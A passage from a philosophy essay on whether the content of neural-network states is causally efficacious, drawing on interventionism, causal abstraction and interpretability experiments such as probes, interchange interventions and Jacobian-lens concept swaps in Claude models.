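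Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, replies by asking what we should hold fixed when we assess a causal claim. We control for other causes so that we don't mistake their effects for those of the variable we are testing. In a drug trial, for example, the patients who take the drug should not also be younger than those who don't, because their youth might explain why they recovered. The exact activation is what makes H "yes" on this occasion, and no experiment could vary H without changing the activation, so it is not a rival cause that we need to control for. Woodward concludes that a property can be efficacious even if it supervenes on another property without being identical to it.

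Baumgartner's standard would also rule out too much. Let k be twice h. We can't change h while holding k fixed, so by that standard h would not cause the output either, and we can invent a variable like k for any other variable. Weslake adds that scientists don't control for such variables before accepting that something is a cause. His version of the reply allows variables into the same causal model only if we can set each independently of the others. We can't do this with h and H, so they can't appear in one model, and the route through h does not invalidate an intervention on H.

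This does not make every supervening property a cause. Whether h is even or odd also supervenes on h, but changing h from even to odd has no definite effect. Changing h from 4 to 3 leaves the output at 1, while changing it from 4 to 1 makes the output 0.

*Anti-reductionist Interventionism* (2023) discusses a challenge from Alexander Gebharter, who argues that the theory of causal Bayesian networks, on which interventionism relies, supports Kim's exclusion argument after all. Woodward's reply still seems right about H, and it would apply equally to circuits and narrow contents. But it works only because nothing can separate H from h. If a property can vary while the activation stays the same, both can appear in one model, and we can test whether the property makes a difference of its own.

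### Two ways to change what h is about

Externalist content is a property of this kind, and Weslake describes two ways to change it. In the loan network, we can change either the surroundings, including the history of training, or the activation:

| What we hold fixed | Change in content | Activation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| the activation | from high credit risk to high need for water | stays at 4 | stays at 1 |
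| the surroundings | from high credit risk to low credit risk | drops from 4 to 1 | drops from 1 to 0 |

The top row presents the argument from externalism as an experiment. Its model contains the activation, the content and the output, and in this model the content does not cause the output. The model in the bottom row replaces the activation with the surroundings, and there the content is a cause, because changing it changes the output. On the interventionist's definitions, one variable causes another if it does so in at least one accurate model, even if it makes no difference in others. So an interventionist can accept externalism, admit that the twins produce the same number, and still hold that content causes the output.

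Rescorla's *The Causal Relevance of Content to Computation* (2012) also uses interventionism to argue that content is causally relevant. It answers a version of Ned Block's paradox about computational minds by rejecting the widespread view that digital computation is the manipulation of symbols by their form. If Rescorla is right, we can't assume that every computation has a meaningless form that we could hold fixed while changing the meaning, as the top row requires. He is in a minority; according to the philosopher Carrie Figdor, the overwhelming majority of writers on the subject deny that externalist content is efficacious in a computational mind, or at least find it highly problematic. She argues that it can be efficacious, and suggests changes to the computational model that would make room for it.

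In the loan network, we can hold the number 4 fixed, whether or not minds have anything comparable. Someone could insist that the bank's network and the farmer's carry out different computations because their states have different meanings. Moving a network from the bank to the field would then change the computation, but the output would still be 1.

Rescorla does not think that meanings have effects in every machine. Weslake reports his point that the reasoning behind the bottom row would also make meaning a cause of what a pocket calculator displays, though both philosophers think it is not. What a calculator's states mean depends on its physical condition and on how people interpret it. If we hold the interpretation fixed and change a state that means 7 into one that means 8, the display changes too.

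However, we can't dismiss every case with this structure. Suppose someone strikes a match in air and it lights. The match would still light if we removed every gas except the oxygen, but not if we removed only the oxygen. The air has the same pattern of effects as the calculator's meanings, yet it did help to light the match. Weslake concludes that interventionists still have to explain what distinguishes the two cases, and why minds are like the air rather than the calculator's meanings.

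The loan network may well be like the air too, but that gives little support to the view that content is causally efficacious. Air helps a match to light because it contains oxygen. Similarly, registering a high credit risk may cause the output because it consists partly in an activation of 4. Being about credit would then play no part in causing the output, just as the nitrogen in air plays no part in lighting the match.

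Retraining the network on different records is not an intervention on the content of h, because it affects the output through the weights, whatever h is about. The training records help to make h about credit, but they also shaped the weights, so different records might have changed both the content and the output. Similarly, lowering the air pressure can both change a barometer's reading and lead to a storm, but this doesn't show that barometers cause storms.

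### Inserting an activation from another run

Interpretability researchers have their own theory of higher-level causes, which builds on interventionism. A complete causal model of a large network would be far too complicated to explain anything. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes *causal abstraction* as the theory researchers use to simplify such a model while remaining faithful to it. Causal abstraction is a relation in which a simpler causal model correctly predicts the effects of interventions on a more detailed one.

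The definition that Geiger and colleagues use requires a way to translate both states of the detailed model and interventions on it into those of the simpler model. We can then intervene on the detailed model, run it and translate the outcome, or translate the intervention first and run the simpler model. If the simpler model is an abstraction of the detailed one, both methods always give the same result. In a simpler model of the loan network, H replaces h. H is "yes" when m exceeds s by at least 2, and the output is 1 when H is "yes". Setting h to 3 in the network gives an output of 1, and so does setting H to "yes" in the simpler model.

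Researchers can't try every possible intervention on a large network, so they often use *interchange interventions*, which take an internal value from a run on one input and insert it into a run on another. For an applicant with m = 1 and s = 1, h is 0. If we insert this 0 into the run for the applicant with m = 5 and s = 1, h drops from 4 to 0 and the output changes from 1 to 0. The simpler model predicts this, because the same interchange changes H from "yes" to "no". *Interchange accuracy* is the share of input pairs for which the network's output after the intervention matches the simpler model's prediction.

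Suppose we test the network on three applicants. A has five missed payments and one year of steady income, B has five missed payments and four years, and C has one missed payment and one year. We insert each applicant's h into a run for each applicant, including their own, which gives nine cases. The output is 1 whenever h comes from A and 0 whenever it comes from B or C. The simpler model predicts all nine outputs correctly, so its accuracy is 100%.

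In a rival model, h holds only the number of missed payments, and the network subtracts the years of income afterwards. Without intervention, this model gives the right output for every applicant. But if we insert A's h into B's run, the rival model subtracts B's four years from A's five missed payments and predicts an output of 0, while the network outputs 1. It also fails when we insert B's h into the run for A or C, where it predicts 1 and the network outputs 0. It is right for only six of the nine pairs, or 67%. Interchange accuracy can therefore show that a claim about what h carries is false, even if the claim fits all of the network's normal behaviour.

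The test shows that h carries the difference between two quantities, but not what they are quantities of, so it cannot distinguish credit from water. We could label H "the credit risk is high" or "the drought is severe", and the accuracy would be 100% either way, because none of the nine predictions depends on the label. The two labels would also get the same score in the field.

### How causal structure constrains content

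Geiger and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that a network's inputs and outputs already have contents, and ask how the states in between get theirs. They do not claim that causal structure alone gives a network's states their content. Under their three criteria, a state represents a property only if it carries information about that property, the system uses this information to perform its task, and the state could misrepresent the property.

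One example is a task with two shapes and two faces, where the right answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. In a simple model of the task, one inner variable is 1 when the faces have the same expression and 0 when they don't. This variable carries information about whether the expressions match, the model's answer depends on it, and it can be wrong. If an experimenter forces it to 0 when both faces are smiling, the model gives the wrong answer. So the variable represents that the faces have the same expression, provided the inputs represent faces. A network that implements the simple model has some state that plays the same causal role, and this state inherits the content.

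For the loan network, this means that if m is about missed payments and s is about steady income, h is about how far one exceeds the other. So the network's causal structure can rule out some contents for h, such as the applicant's star sign, even if content is not efficacious. But this account only derives h's content from the content of the inputs, which it takes for granted, and the twins differ in what their inputs are about. Like Heemskerk's standard, it also does not establish that h is about credit risk.

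Errors raise a further difficulty. Suppose that a faulty copy of the loan network outputs 1 for m = 3 and s = 2, although the difference is only 1, but otherwise works normally. We would like to say that it mistook a low risk for a high one. But we could add this exception to the simpler model, which would then describe the faulty network perfectly and imply that nothing had gone wrong. To count the output as a mistake, we have to prefer a model that fits less well. Geiger and colleagues suggest that we might do so because simpler models may be better at predicting behaviour in general, or because the larger system containing the network may treat the output as an error and tend to correct it. At the bank, the larger system would include the staff and the borrowers, so the second reason depends on something outside the network.

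### When every algorithm fits

In the loan network, one unit corresponds to one variable, but trained networks usually spread a variable over many units. Suppose a larger network records an applicant's risk r and the size of the loan z in two units, with activations u = r + z and v = r − z. Neither unit records the risk by itself, but r is half the sum of u and v. A mapping like this, which only adds up multiples of activations, is *linear*. To lower r by 3 without changing z, an experimenter has to lower both u and v by 3. Geiger and colleagues report that in a network trained on a matching task like the one with shapes and faces, no grouping of units corresponded to the variables of the simple model. The researchers found the variables by rotating the space of activations, which is also a linear mapping.

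The definition of causal abstraction does not require linear mappings, however. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if we allow any mapping at all, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that meets five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
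3. In every layer, each possible output has some pattern of activations that would produce it.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's variables, in the right order.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

The theorem covers interventions, such as interchange interventions, that use values the network or the algorithm could reach by processing inputs. Sutter and colleagues consider its assumptions reasonable and show, for example, that a transformer, the type of network behind most chatbots, almost certainly meets the second assumption before training, if we ignore rounding. The loan network does not meet it, since inputs of 5 and 1 give the same h as inputs of 6 and 2.

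A larger network that performs the same task might meet all five assumptions. One needlessly complicated algorithm for this task first records whether the number of missed payments is odd. It then compares the missed payments with the years of income in the usual way, but reverses its answer if the record is false of the applicant. In normal use the record is always true, so the algorithm always gives the right output. If we insert the record from an applicant with two missed payments into the run for the applicant with five, the output changes from 1 to 0. If the larger network meets the assumptions, the theorem implies that it does the same under some mapping.

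Such a mapping works roughly like an enormous look-up table. Each input produces its own pattern of activations, which the mapping can use to look up what the algorithm would have recorded. Each output is also produced by some pattern, so the mapping can translate any exchange of records into a pattern that gives the output the algorithm requires. The fit between the silly algorithm and the network therefore comes largely from the mapping.

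Sutter and colleagues trained such mappings to see whether they can be found in practice. The non-linear ones were invertible neural networks. The researchers first used a small three-layer network that had learned a matching task with more than 99% accuracy. With linear mappings, interchange accuracy for two of the algorithms they tried was high in the first two layers and much lower in the third, which might suggest that the relevant variables are in the early layers. With non-linear mappings, it was close to perfect in every layer. The most complex mappings reached over 80% even on untrained networks with random weights.

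Sutter and colleagues found more striking results in language models. They used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million weights, which are small by current standards. The task was to complete sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to somebody, so the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm had one inner variable, which recorded the order of the names. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million weights had learned the task. Yet with a non-linear mapping, the algorithm fitted models of every size, though it fitted the two smallest less well after training. It fitted models with random weights perfectly. The largest model began to get the task right only after about 3,000 steps of training, but with an eight-layer mapping the algorithm fitted it almost perfectly at every stage, including before training.

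These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes the network can do the task. If high interchange accuracy were enough for representation, a network with random weights would represent the order of the names in a sentence, and it would be unclear what anyone could learn by finding that representation in a trained network.

### Restricting the mapping

Researchers who allow only linear mappings may miss variables that a network uses but encodes nonlinearly, but if they allow every mapping, they learn nothing from finding one that works. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose a point in between. They compare the problem to an older, unresolved debate about how complex a tool researchers may use to extract information from a network's activations.

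There is some evidence in favour of linear mappings. In the largest Pythia model, their interchange accuracy rose during training along with the model's performance, and came close to perfect only at the end. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to take this as a sign that the variable is linearly encoded, but say they can't justify the inference formally. Linear mappings also sometimes scored higher on the task than the model itself, so they too may have been learning the task instead of finding what the model had learned. Geiger and colleagues mention small networks that store sequences of symbols in a clearly non-linear way, but they knew of no pretrained large language model that encoded a causal variable non-linearly. Allowing only linear mappings may therefore be less risky for language models than for networks in general.

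Another option is to require a mapping to work on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues tested a mapping on sentences with names that had not appeared in its training, its accuracy was low. A mapping that had really found where the model represents the order of names should work whatever the names are. The test is not infallible, since in the main experiments the mappings did well on new examples of the kind they were trained on.

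Geiger and colleagues emphasise this requirement most. They accept the theorem, and accept that a network implements every algorithm for which there is a mapping, however contrived, because the mapping shows how to control the network. They add that contrived mappings are very hard to learn. This was true for an algorithm that merely copies its first input, where accuracy stayed at about 50%, but not for the name-order algorithm. They mainly argue that a true claim about implementation may explain very little, because we usually want an explanation to help us predict what a system will do in situations we have not observed. If a child solves the task with shapes and faces by judging whether each pair matches, she should also be able to solve it with arrows. A language model that can tell whether a price in Canadian dollars lies between two numbers should be able to do the same with Turkish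 lira.

None of these restrictions distinguishes the twins. A mapping from h to H is just as linear for the farmer's network as for the bank's. New cases come from the outside world, so testing on them could separate the twins, but only after we decide that new borrowers are the right cases for one network and new fields for the other, and we can't work that out from the weights. The bank's network might then do well on borrowers from another country, and the farmer's badly on another type of soil.

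## What experiments on networks show about content

In a neural network, unlike in a brain, researchers can read every activation, change a single number halfway through a calculation, and run the same input again to see what difference the change made. They can reasonably hope that such experiments will settle some questions that arguments about twins and supervenience have left open.

Most of the experiments read or change a network's activations. An experimenter could instead keep the activations the same and change what the network learned from or what it is connected to. Only such an experiment would vary externalist content on its own.

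### Reading a property from the activations

Researchers often test whether a network has information about some property of its input by training a *probe*, a separate program that predicts the property from the network's activations. For example, they might run a language model on thousands of sentences, record the activations at one layer, and train a probe to predict whether each sentence's subject is singular or plural. If the probe does well on new sentences, the activations contained that information.

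Even if a probe can read a property from a network's activations, it does not follow that the network uses that property. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, imagine throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. With good enough equipment, someone could work out the word from the ripples, but the pond does not represent the word. A probe can also succeed by picking up an accidental correlation. Suppose a larger loan network has a unit that records the applicant's age, and every weight leading out of that unit is 0. A probe could read the age perfectly, yet changing the unit's value would never change a decision. If older applicants tend to miss fewer payments, the unit would even predict refusals fairly well.

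Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, discuss a different sort of refusal, in which a chatbot declines a harmful request. If the activations at some layer predict whether the chatbot will decline, we have learned that refusal is decodable there, but not that the layer computes or represents refusal, because earlier layers may encode something else that affects both these activations and the answer. Similarly, the short descriptions that researchers often attach to features may predict very well when a feature is active, even if they give no information about what the feature does.

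A more recent technique uses causal information to choose the label in the first place. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, applied it to several versions of Claude. At each word or piece of a word in a text, a language model keeps a long list of numbers, the *residual stream*, which every layer reads and adds to. Gurnee and colleagues measured how a slight change to this list at one layer would change the list at the final layer, for the same word and all later ones, and averaged the result over a thousand prompts. This gives a matrix J for each layer. They then read a state h with the formula

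lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

Here norm rescales the numbers, W is the model's own table for turning a final state into a score for each word, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The highest-scoring words are those that a state like h, on average, makes the model more likely to produce now or later. This method is called the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 processed the words "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens picked out "spider" in the middle layers. That word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, "8".

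Even a label chosen in this way may not describe anything the model is using at the time. In another experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read short passages that never named the language they were in. It had to name the language, answer a question that depended on it (such as naming a famous author who wrote in it), continue the passage, or say whether the passage switched languages partway through. With a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared among the top words in the readings for all four tasks, and over eight passages the name of the language appeared about equally often in each task. The model used this state in only two of the four tasks, although the readings alone would suggest that it used the state in all of them.

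Readings can also miss information that a model uses. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with lines of limited width, it broke its own lines at about the right column, so it must have tracked their length somehow. But no numbers appeared among the J-lens words until the experimenters asked about line length.

### Swapping one concept for another

Researchers have to change a state to find out what it does. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) describes *activation patching* as running a network on one prompt while copying in some of its activations from a run on another. The interchange interventions used to test causal abstractions are a form of activation patching.

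Gurnee and colleagues used a narrower change, which needs no second run. At each layer, every word in the model's vocabulary has its own direction in the space of activations. Suppose a state contains 5 units of the "spider" direction and 1 unit of the "ant" direction. The experimenters exchange the two amounts:

new h = h − 4 · v(spider) + 4 · v(ant)

where each v is the direction for that word. They leave everything else in the state alone and let the model carry on. When they did this at every position in the prompt about webs, the answer changed from "8" to "6".

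This result is more impressive than getting a model to say a different word. In a simpler test, Sonnet 4.5 thought of a sport and then named it, and swapping "soccer" for "rugby" made it say "rugby". A sceptic could reply that the swap had only pushed the model towards saying "rugby". In the "ant" test, nobody pushed the model towards "6", so the later layers must have done with "ant" what they normally do with whatever animal the prompt describes.

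Other swaps had similarly indirect effects. The model completed a couplet that began "The soldier marched into the night" with a line ending in "coming fight". When the experimenters swapped the planned rhyme "fight" for "light", the line ended in "morning light", so the word before the rhyme changed too. In another case, the model answered in Chinese that the opposite of "small" is "big". When the experimenters swapped the *English* directions for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer", the model answered with the Chinese word for "long".

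The experimenters also tried 50 prompts that required an unstated intermediate step, each time swapping in a random item of the same type. The right answer for the new item ranked first in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps can fail for many reasons, so rates below 100% are unsurprising. In a related test, they made the same swap in several prompts, such as replacing France with China in questions about a country's capital, language and continent. This worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the swap's strength. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present before the swap.

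The "spider" direction might contain some of the "8" direction, in which case the swap would work only by adding some of the "6" direction. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by swapping either the intermediate concepts or the answers over different ranges of layers. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect about 17% earlier in the network. If that swap had worked only by adding the answer, both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

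The experimenters also built a representation of each intermediate concept without using the J-lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the same concept in different words. They split each representation into a part made from at most 25 J-lens directions and a remainder. The J-lens part accounted for only 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28%, and in only 6% when the relevant J-lens directions were held at their original values. This is good evidence that a small and quite specific part of the vehicle produces most of the effect.

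### What other researchers found

Anthropic invited outside comments on the work and published them as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). One commentator, Neel Nanda, leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the insides of language models. He and two collaborators repeated several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model.

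The replication had mixed results. Swaps had a weak but positive effect on what the model said it had thought of. The replication also reproduced the multilingual result. Swaps of intermediate concepts changed the answers to questions with an unstated step, but swapping the answer worked better throughout. The tests with poetry and arithmetic failed. Nanda thinks this may be because of mistakes in the replication or because Qwen is a weaker model. He is still persuaded that language models store intermediate results in something like a working memory, and that the J-lens gives imperfect access to it.

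The result for unstated steps does not by itself settle how we should label the states. Asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model might first work out "France" and then look up its capital. Or it might combine a general direction for things French with a separate finding that the question is about a capital, and so get "Paris". Swapping "France" for another country would change the answer either way. Nanda doubts that Claude works in the second way, because swapping the intermediate in its middle layers was more effective than swapping the answer. In some of the Qwen prompts, the two swaps were about equally effective. In those cases "France" may be the wrong label for the state, even though the state helps to cause the answer.

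Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, ran the same experiments on two models that pass their activations through the same layers several times. One of them, Ouro, tends to reconstruct the original content on each loop, so an experimenter has to maintain a change through all the remaining loops. In the other, Huginn, swapping a concept that the model had computed itself changed its words accordingly 98% of the time, but the model named none of the 97 concepts that the experimenters injected from outside. A state may therefore still matter when changing it has no effect, because the network may have undone the change or the experimenter may have made it in the wrong way. In one case, Wang and Reid found that removing a single direction had no effect, but removing ten did.

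Timing matters in ordinary models too. *MicroLens* (2026) describes a model that gives the opposite of a word, answering "due" for "undue". Swapping "undue" for "rural" changes the answer to "urban", but only at layers 18 to 20. Before that, the J-lens does not pick out either word at that position. From layer 21 on, later positions in the text already carry information about the word, so changing it at its original position no longer affects the answer. Similarly, when an experimenter replaced the activations at the word "Russia" with those from a matching prompt about Japan, the model answered "Tokyo" if the change came by layer 21 and "Moscow" if it came later.

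Some content-like information lies outside the part of a model's state that the J-lens can describe. In one case from *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), swapping that part left the model's acceptance rate between 45% and 47%, while swapping the rest of the state reduced it to zero. The J-lens reading of the state consisted of connecting words such as "but" and "instead". The words a model is disposed to say can therefore be a poor guide to what drives its behaviour.

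### Does the state represent the language?

Swaps show that a state has certain effects, but showing that the state *represents* something takes a further argument. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) offers three criteria for when a state represents a property, which are drawn from the philosophy of cognitive science and are much like those of Geiger and colleagues. The state must carry information about the property, the system must use that information, and the state must be able to misrepresent the property.

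Harding wanted criteria that researchers can test. Suppose BERT, an early language model, wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and someone suggests that it represented "waltzes" as a verb. A probe could show whether BERT's activations carry information about parts of speech. If BERT uses that information, removing it should make its classifications less accurate. If the suggestion is right, changing the activations to mark "waltzes" as a noun should lead BERT to classify the sentence as grammatical.

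In the experiment with the Spanish passage, the J-lens readings are evidence of *information*, since the name of the right language appeared in all four tasks. To test for *use*, Gurnee and colleagues replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model read the question. The model then said that the passage was in French. It named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, and gave "Bonjour" instead of "Hola" when asked for the word for "hello". But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed when a French sentence interrupted the Spanish. So by Harding's criteria, the state represents the language when the model names an author, but the experiment gives no reason to think it does when the model continues the text.

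*Misrepresentation* is harder to judge. After the swap, the state seems to misrepresent the passage as French, and the model makes the mistakes we would expect of someone who believed that. But the experimenters caused the error. A more convincing case would start with a passage whose language the model misidentified without intervention. If correcting the state also corrected the answers, the misrepresentation would explain one of the model's own mistakes, which is largely what Harding wants the criterion for.

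The swaps test the label "French" fairly severely, because one change to the state produced the right author, greeting and pre-euro currency for France. Each further question rules out some rival labels. There would be no reason to expect "Hugo" if the state merely raised the probability of the word "French", or "Bonjour" if it were about literature.

Some rival labels make the same predictions, however. The state in the first experiment might be about ants, or about what people usually write where the word "ant" occurs, and both labels predict the answer "6". Harding's criteria do not distinguish between them, because they take the task and the right label for each input as given. Like interchange accuracy, they also do not determine whether h represents credit risk or the need for water, since h would pass as representing either if we labelled its inputs accordingly.

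Harding remarks that content supervenes on the vehicle that bears it. An externalist cannot accept this, since the twins have the same vehicle but different contents. But the tests do not depend on this remark, because they concern the activations and the labels. An externalist can use them after deciding on other grounds what the labels should be.

### When an intervention misleads

Changing a state can alter the output in the expected way even when the network does not normally produce its outputs by that route. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey of tools that break activations into simpler features, illustrates this with a small numerical example. A similar case is easy to construct for the loan network.

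Suppose the network has three inner units, p, q and h. Both p and h compute max(0, m − s), but nothing reads p. The unit q is 0 for every applicant. The output is 1 if q + h is at least 2. Take applicant A, with five missed payments and one year of steady income, and applicant C, with one of each:

| | p | q | h | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C, with A's value along (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
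| C, with A's p and q | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C, with A's h | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 |

An experimenter suspects that the network stores the risk along the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which mixes p and q equally. A probe seems to confirm this. The amount of v is 4/√2 in A's state and 0 in C's, and measuring it is enough to tell exactly how risky an applicant is. The experimenter then raises the amount of v in C's state to match A's by adding (4/√2) · v, which is (2, 2, 0). The network refuses C.

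The direction has passed both a probe and an intervention, but it plays no part in the network's normal decisions. Nothing in the network uses p, and q is always 0 in normal runs. The intervention worked only because it moved some of the information in p to q, giving q a nonzero value. The table shows one way to catch the mistake. If A's values of p and q carried the decision, copying both into C's run would change the output. It does not, although copying h does.

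*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) lists the assumptions behind activation patching, including that the patch does not activate parallel circuits that are normally dormant and that the components researchers have picked out account for all the causal pathways.

A unit described as "dormant" may only have been inactive on the inputs tested. For example, q might rise when an applicant has been bankrupt, and the tests might have included no bankrupts. In that case q is part of the network's ordinary workings, and the experimenter was wrong to dismiss it as idle. This is a good reason to test on a wide range of inputs. But the original claim still fails, because the network did not refuse A by way of q.

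There is some evidence that the swap from spider to ant did not work by such an unusual route. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to say. In the strongest version of this treatment, accuracy on questions with an unstated step fell almost to zero, while performance on tasks such as judging a text's sentiment hardly fell. Removing a direction does not introduce a foreign concept, so the result suggests that the model normally needs these states. But removal can have side effects too. Removing v from applicant A's state in the example above would lower q to −2, another value it never normally has.

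Joshi and colleagues ask which claims each kind of evidence supports. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions: whether two things are correlated, whether changing one changes the other, and whether, in a particular case, changing one *would have* changed the other. If we can make a chatbot refuse by changing its activations, we may say that this change causes refusals under the conditions we tested, but not that we have found *the* mechanism of refusal or that the change would still work against new attempts to get round it. If we show that a certain change would have made the chatbot refuse a particular prompt it complied with, that result doesn't tell us what the change would do on other prompts.

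They regard questions about what would have happened as largely unverifiable without specially controlled data. This seems too pessimistic about activations, since anyone with the weights can run the same prompt again, change an activation and see what the model would have produced. It is much harder to know that the change altered only one concept. If the "ant" direction also carries a little of "insect" or "small", we have seen what happens when all of these change together. An experiment can therefore show beyond serious doubt that a vehicle is efficacious without establishing that its label is correct.

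### Changing the history and keeping the numbers

All these interventions change the vehicle, as lowering h from 4 to 1 does. The argument from externalism is about cases where the activations stay the same but the history or surroundings change.

Joshi and colleagues compare studying a network to studying two iron filings, one magnetised and one not. The filings look the same and weigh the same, and we can tell them apart only with a magnet. What we can find out about a network likewise depends on what we do to it. No probe, swap or patch can tell the twin networks apart, because each gives the same result in the bank's network as in the farmer's. To distinguish them, we have to examine something outside the weights.

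It would not be hard to train two networks with the same initial weights, one on records of borrowers and the other on records of crops, selected so that both files contain the same numbers in the same order. Since training is only a calculation on those numbers, the networks would end up with identical weights. The next step would be to run each network both at a bank and in a crop field.

We already know how the outputs will compare. For inputs of 5 and 1, both networks will output 1 in both places. But the theories of content disagree about what h is about. For the network that learned from borrowers, they give these answers:

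| What determines content | At the bank | Moved to the field |
|---|---|---|
| What the state indicated during learning (Dretske) | credit risk | credit risk |
| How people use the network now | credit risk | need for water |
| Learning, or later success that keeps the network in service (Shea) | credit risk | credit risk at first, perhaps need for water later |
| Only what is inside the network | a difference of 4 | a difference of 4 |
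| The scientist's choice of description (Egan) | probably credit risk | probably need for water |

Dretske's theory has a more surprising consequence for the other network, which learned from crops. If the bank used both networks to score the same applicants, this one would represent a need for water, even though it would refuse exactly the same people as the first.

If we changed a network's history but kept its weights and surroundings fixed, its outputs and success rate would stay the same. We can work out how many borrowers it will be right about from its weights and the people who apply, without knowing its history. Moving a network from the bank to the field can change its success rate, as it did with the unusual soil, but we can predict that without a theory of content by comparing the borrowers with the fields directly.

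A follower of Dretske can answer that this experiment hides the influence of history by holding the weights fixed, since for Dretske history explains the wiring. We should instead change the correlation in the training records and let the weights adjust. This reply is reasonable, and the weight in the single-weight network does adjust this way. But such an experiment changes the vehicle along with the history, so it cannot show that content makes a difference on its own. It supports the weaker claim that facts about borrowers help to explain why the network has its vehicle.

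Language models raise a further problem, because people made nearly everything these models learn from. *Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, a 2026 conference abstract, points out that our best theories of representation were built for animals, which are in direct causal contact with the world and whose inner states have functions because of natural selection. It is unclear whether training a network counts as the right sort of selection or learning, and whether a link to the world that runs through people's writing is enough for a model's states to be about the world and not just about the writing.

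Two language models could be trained in the same way in two worlds that contain exactly the same texts, but where the eight-legged creatures called "spiders" belong to different species. The models would have the same weights, and in each, replacing the internal state for "spider" with the one for "ant" would change the output from "8" to "6". If content depends on what the writers were talking about, the two models' "spider" states are about different animals, but if it depends only on the patterns in the writing, they have the same content.

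Experiments may not settle whether a model's internal state is about the world or about what people write, even in cases where the writers are wrong. Suppose that most of the texts a model learned from give the wrong number of legs for some obscure animal, and the model repeats the mistake. If the state is about the animal, the model has misrepresented it, but if the state is about what people write, the model has represented that correctly. We could swap the state, find where in the network the wrong number comes from, and even correct it, and people who hold either view could accept every result.

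## What the explanations people give and accept can show

People give and accept content-level explanations of networks without first settling on a theory of content. How they treat these explanations, especially when they withdraw one, is also evidence about whether the explanations must be causal. If people drop an explanation as soon as they learn that the reason it cites had no effect, they probably meant it causally.

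A reason might turn out to have had no effect in either of two ways. Suppose a bank tells an applicant that its network refused her because it registered a high credit risk. An auditor then finds that somebody had disconnected h, and that a unit recording star signs determined the decision. The bank would have to withdraw its explanation. Suppose instead that h was working normally, but a philosopher persuades the bank that h produced the 1 because it was 4, not because it was about credit. The bank would probably not correct its explanation. Disputes about real systems are nearly always over discoveries like the auditor's.

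### Enough to judge a decision

Researchers often explain a network by building a much simpler model that predicts its outputs fairly well, and presenting that model as the network's reasons. Critics object that such explanations are incomplete and may not follow the network's actual calculation. Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, argues that they are often good enough for judging whether a decision was justified. On his view, they must have an intentional structure, citing something like beliefs and goals, and must track the system's behaviour so that we can predict what it would do with other inputs.

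Part of the argument is that we already accept such explanations from people. A council that bans tall buildings may explain that it believes the ban is necessary to protect nearby recreational facilities. Nobody demands brain scans of the members who voted for it, and the scans would be far less useful than the two or three considerations that influenced them. If a network takes over an official's job, Zerilli thinks it should by default meet the same standard as the official, whose brain is no easier to interpret. A complete list of the network's calculations might even hide what a person affected by its decision needs to know.

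One of Zerilli's examples is a network that distinguished wolves from huskies by relying on snow, because the wolves in its training photographs generally had snow behind them. The explanation "It believed that snow indicates a wolf" is short and lets people predict the network's mistakes. It also shows that the classification was unjustified, since snow has nothing to do with being a wolf.

Zerilli adopts Dennett's intentional stance, so he requires only that attributing this belief to the network make it easier to predict, and does not claim that some state inside the network carries the belief. If easier prediction is enough, his explanations might still hold after the auditor's discovery. But he also says that to judge whether an action was justified, we must know that the factors cited were "in fact operative", meaning that we could reliably predict the same outcome from them if events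 were replayed.

Zerilli's own hardest case raises a problem for that definition. A network scores prisoners' risk of reoffending using their age and criminal history, which correlate with race, but it does not use race itself. An explanation citing race might then predict most of the scores, much as living in the north of the city predicted the bank's refusals. Yet Zerilli says that such an explanation would be "in some measure misleading", because something else determined the score. He thinks it would still be valuable because it predicts the scores and reflects a real correlation.

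As in the bank's case, changing an input would expose the mistake, since a shorter record could lower a prisoner's score while his race stayed the same. If replaying events includes such input changes, an operative factor is very close to what an interventionist calls a cause. If it doesn't, Zerilli's definition cannot explain why the racial explanation misleads. Either way, his judgment about the case depends on what made a difference to the score. The distinction between race and record also matters to the prisoner, who would fail if he complained that the network used his race but might succeed if he complained that it relied on a record lengthened by discriminatory policing.

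Zerilli accepts that people sometimes need a deeper explanation, for example when the intentional one predicts badly. He also suggests that we should expect more detailed explanations of simpler systems, whose workings hardly amount to a decision. The loan network is about as simple as a system can be, so the bank could just give the applicant the formula.

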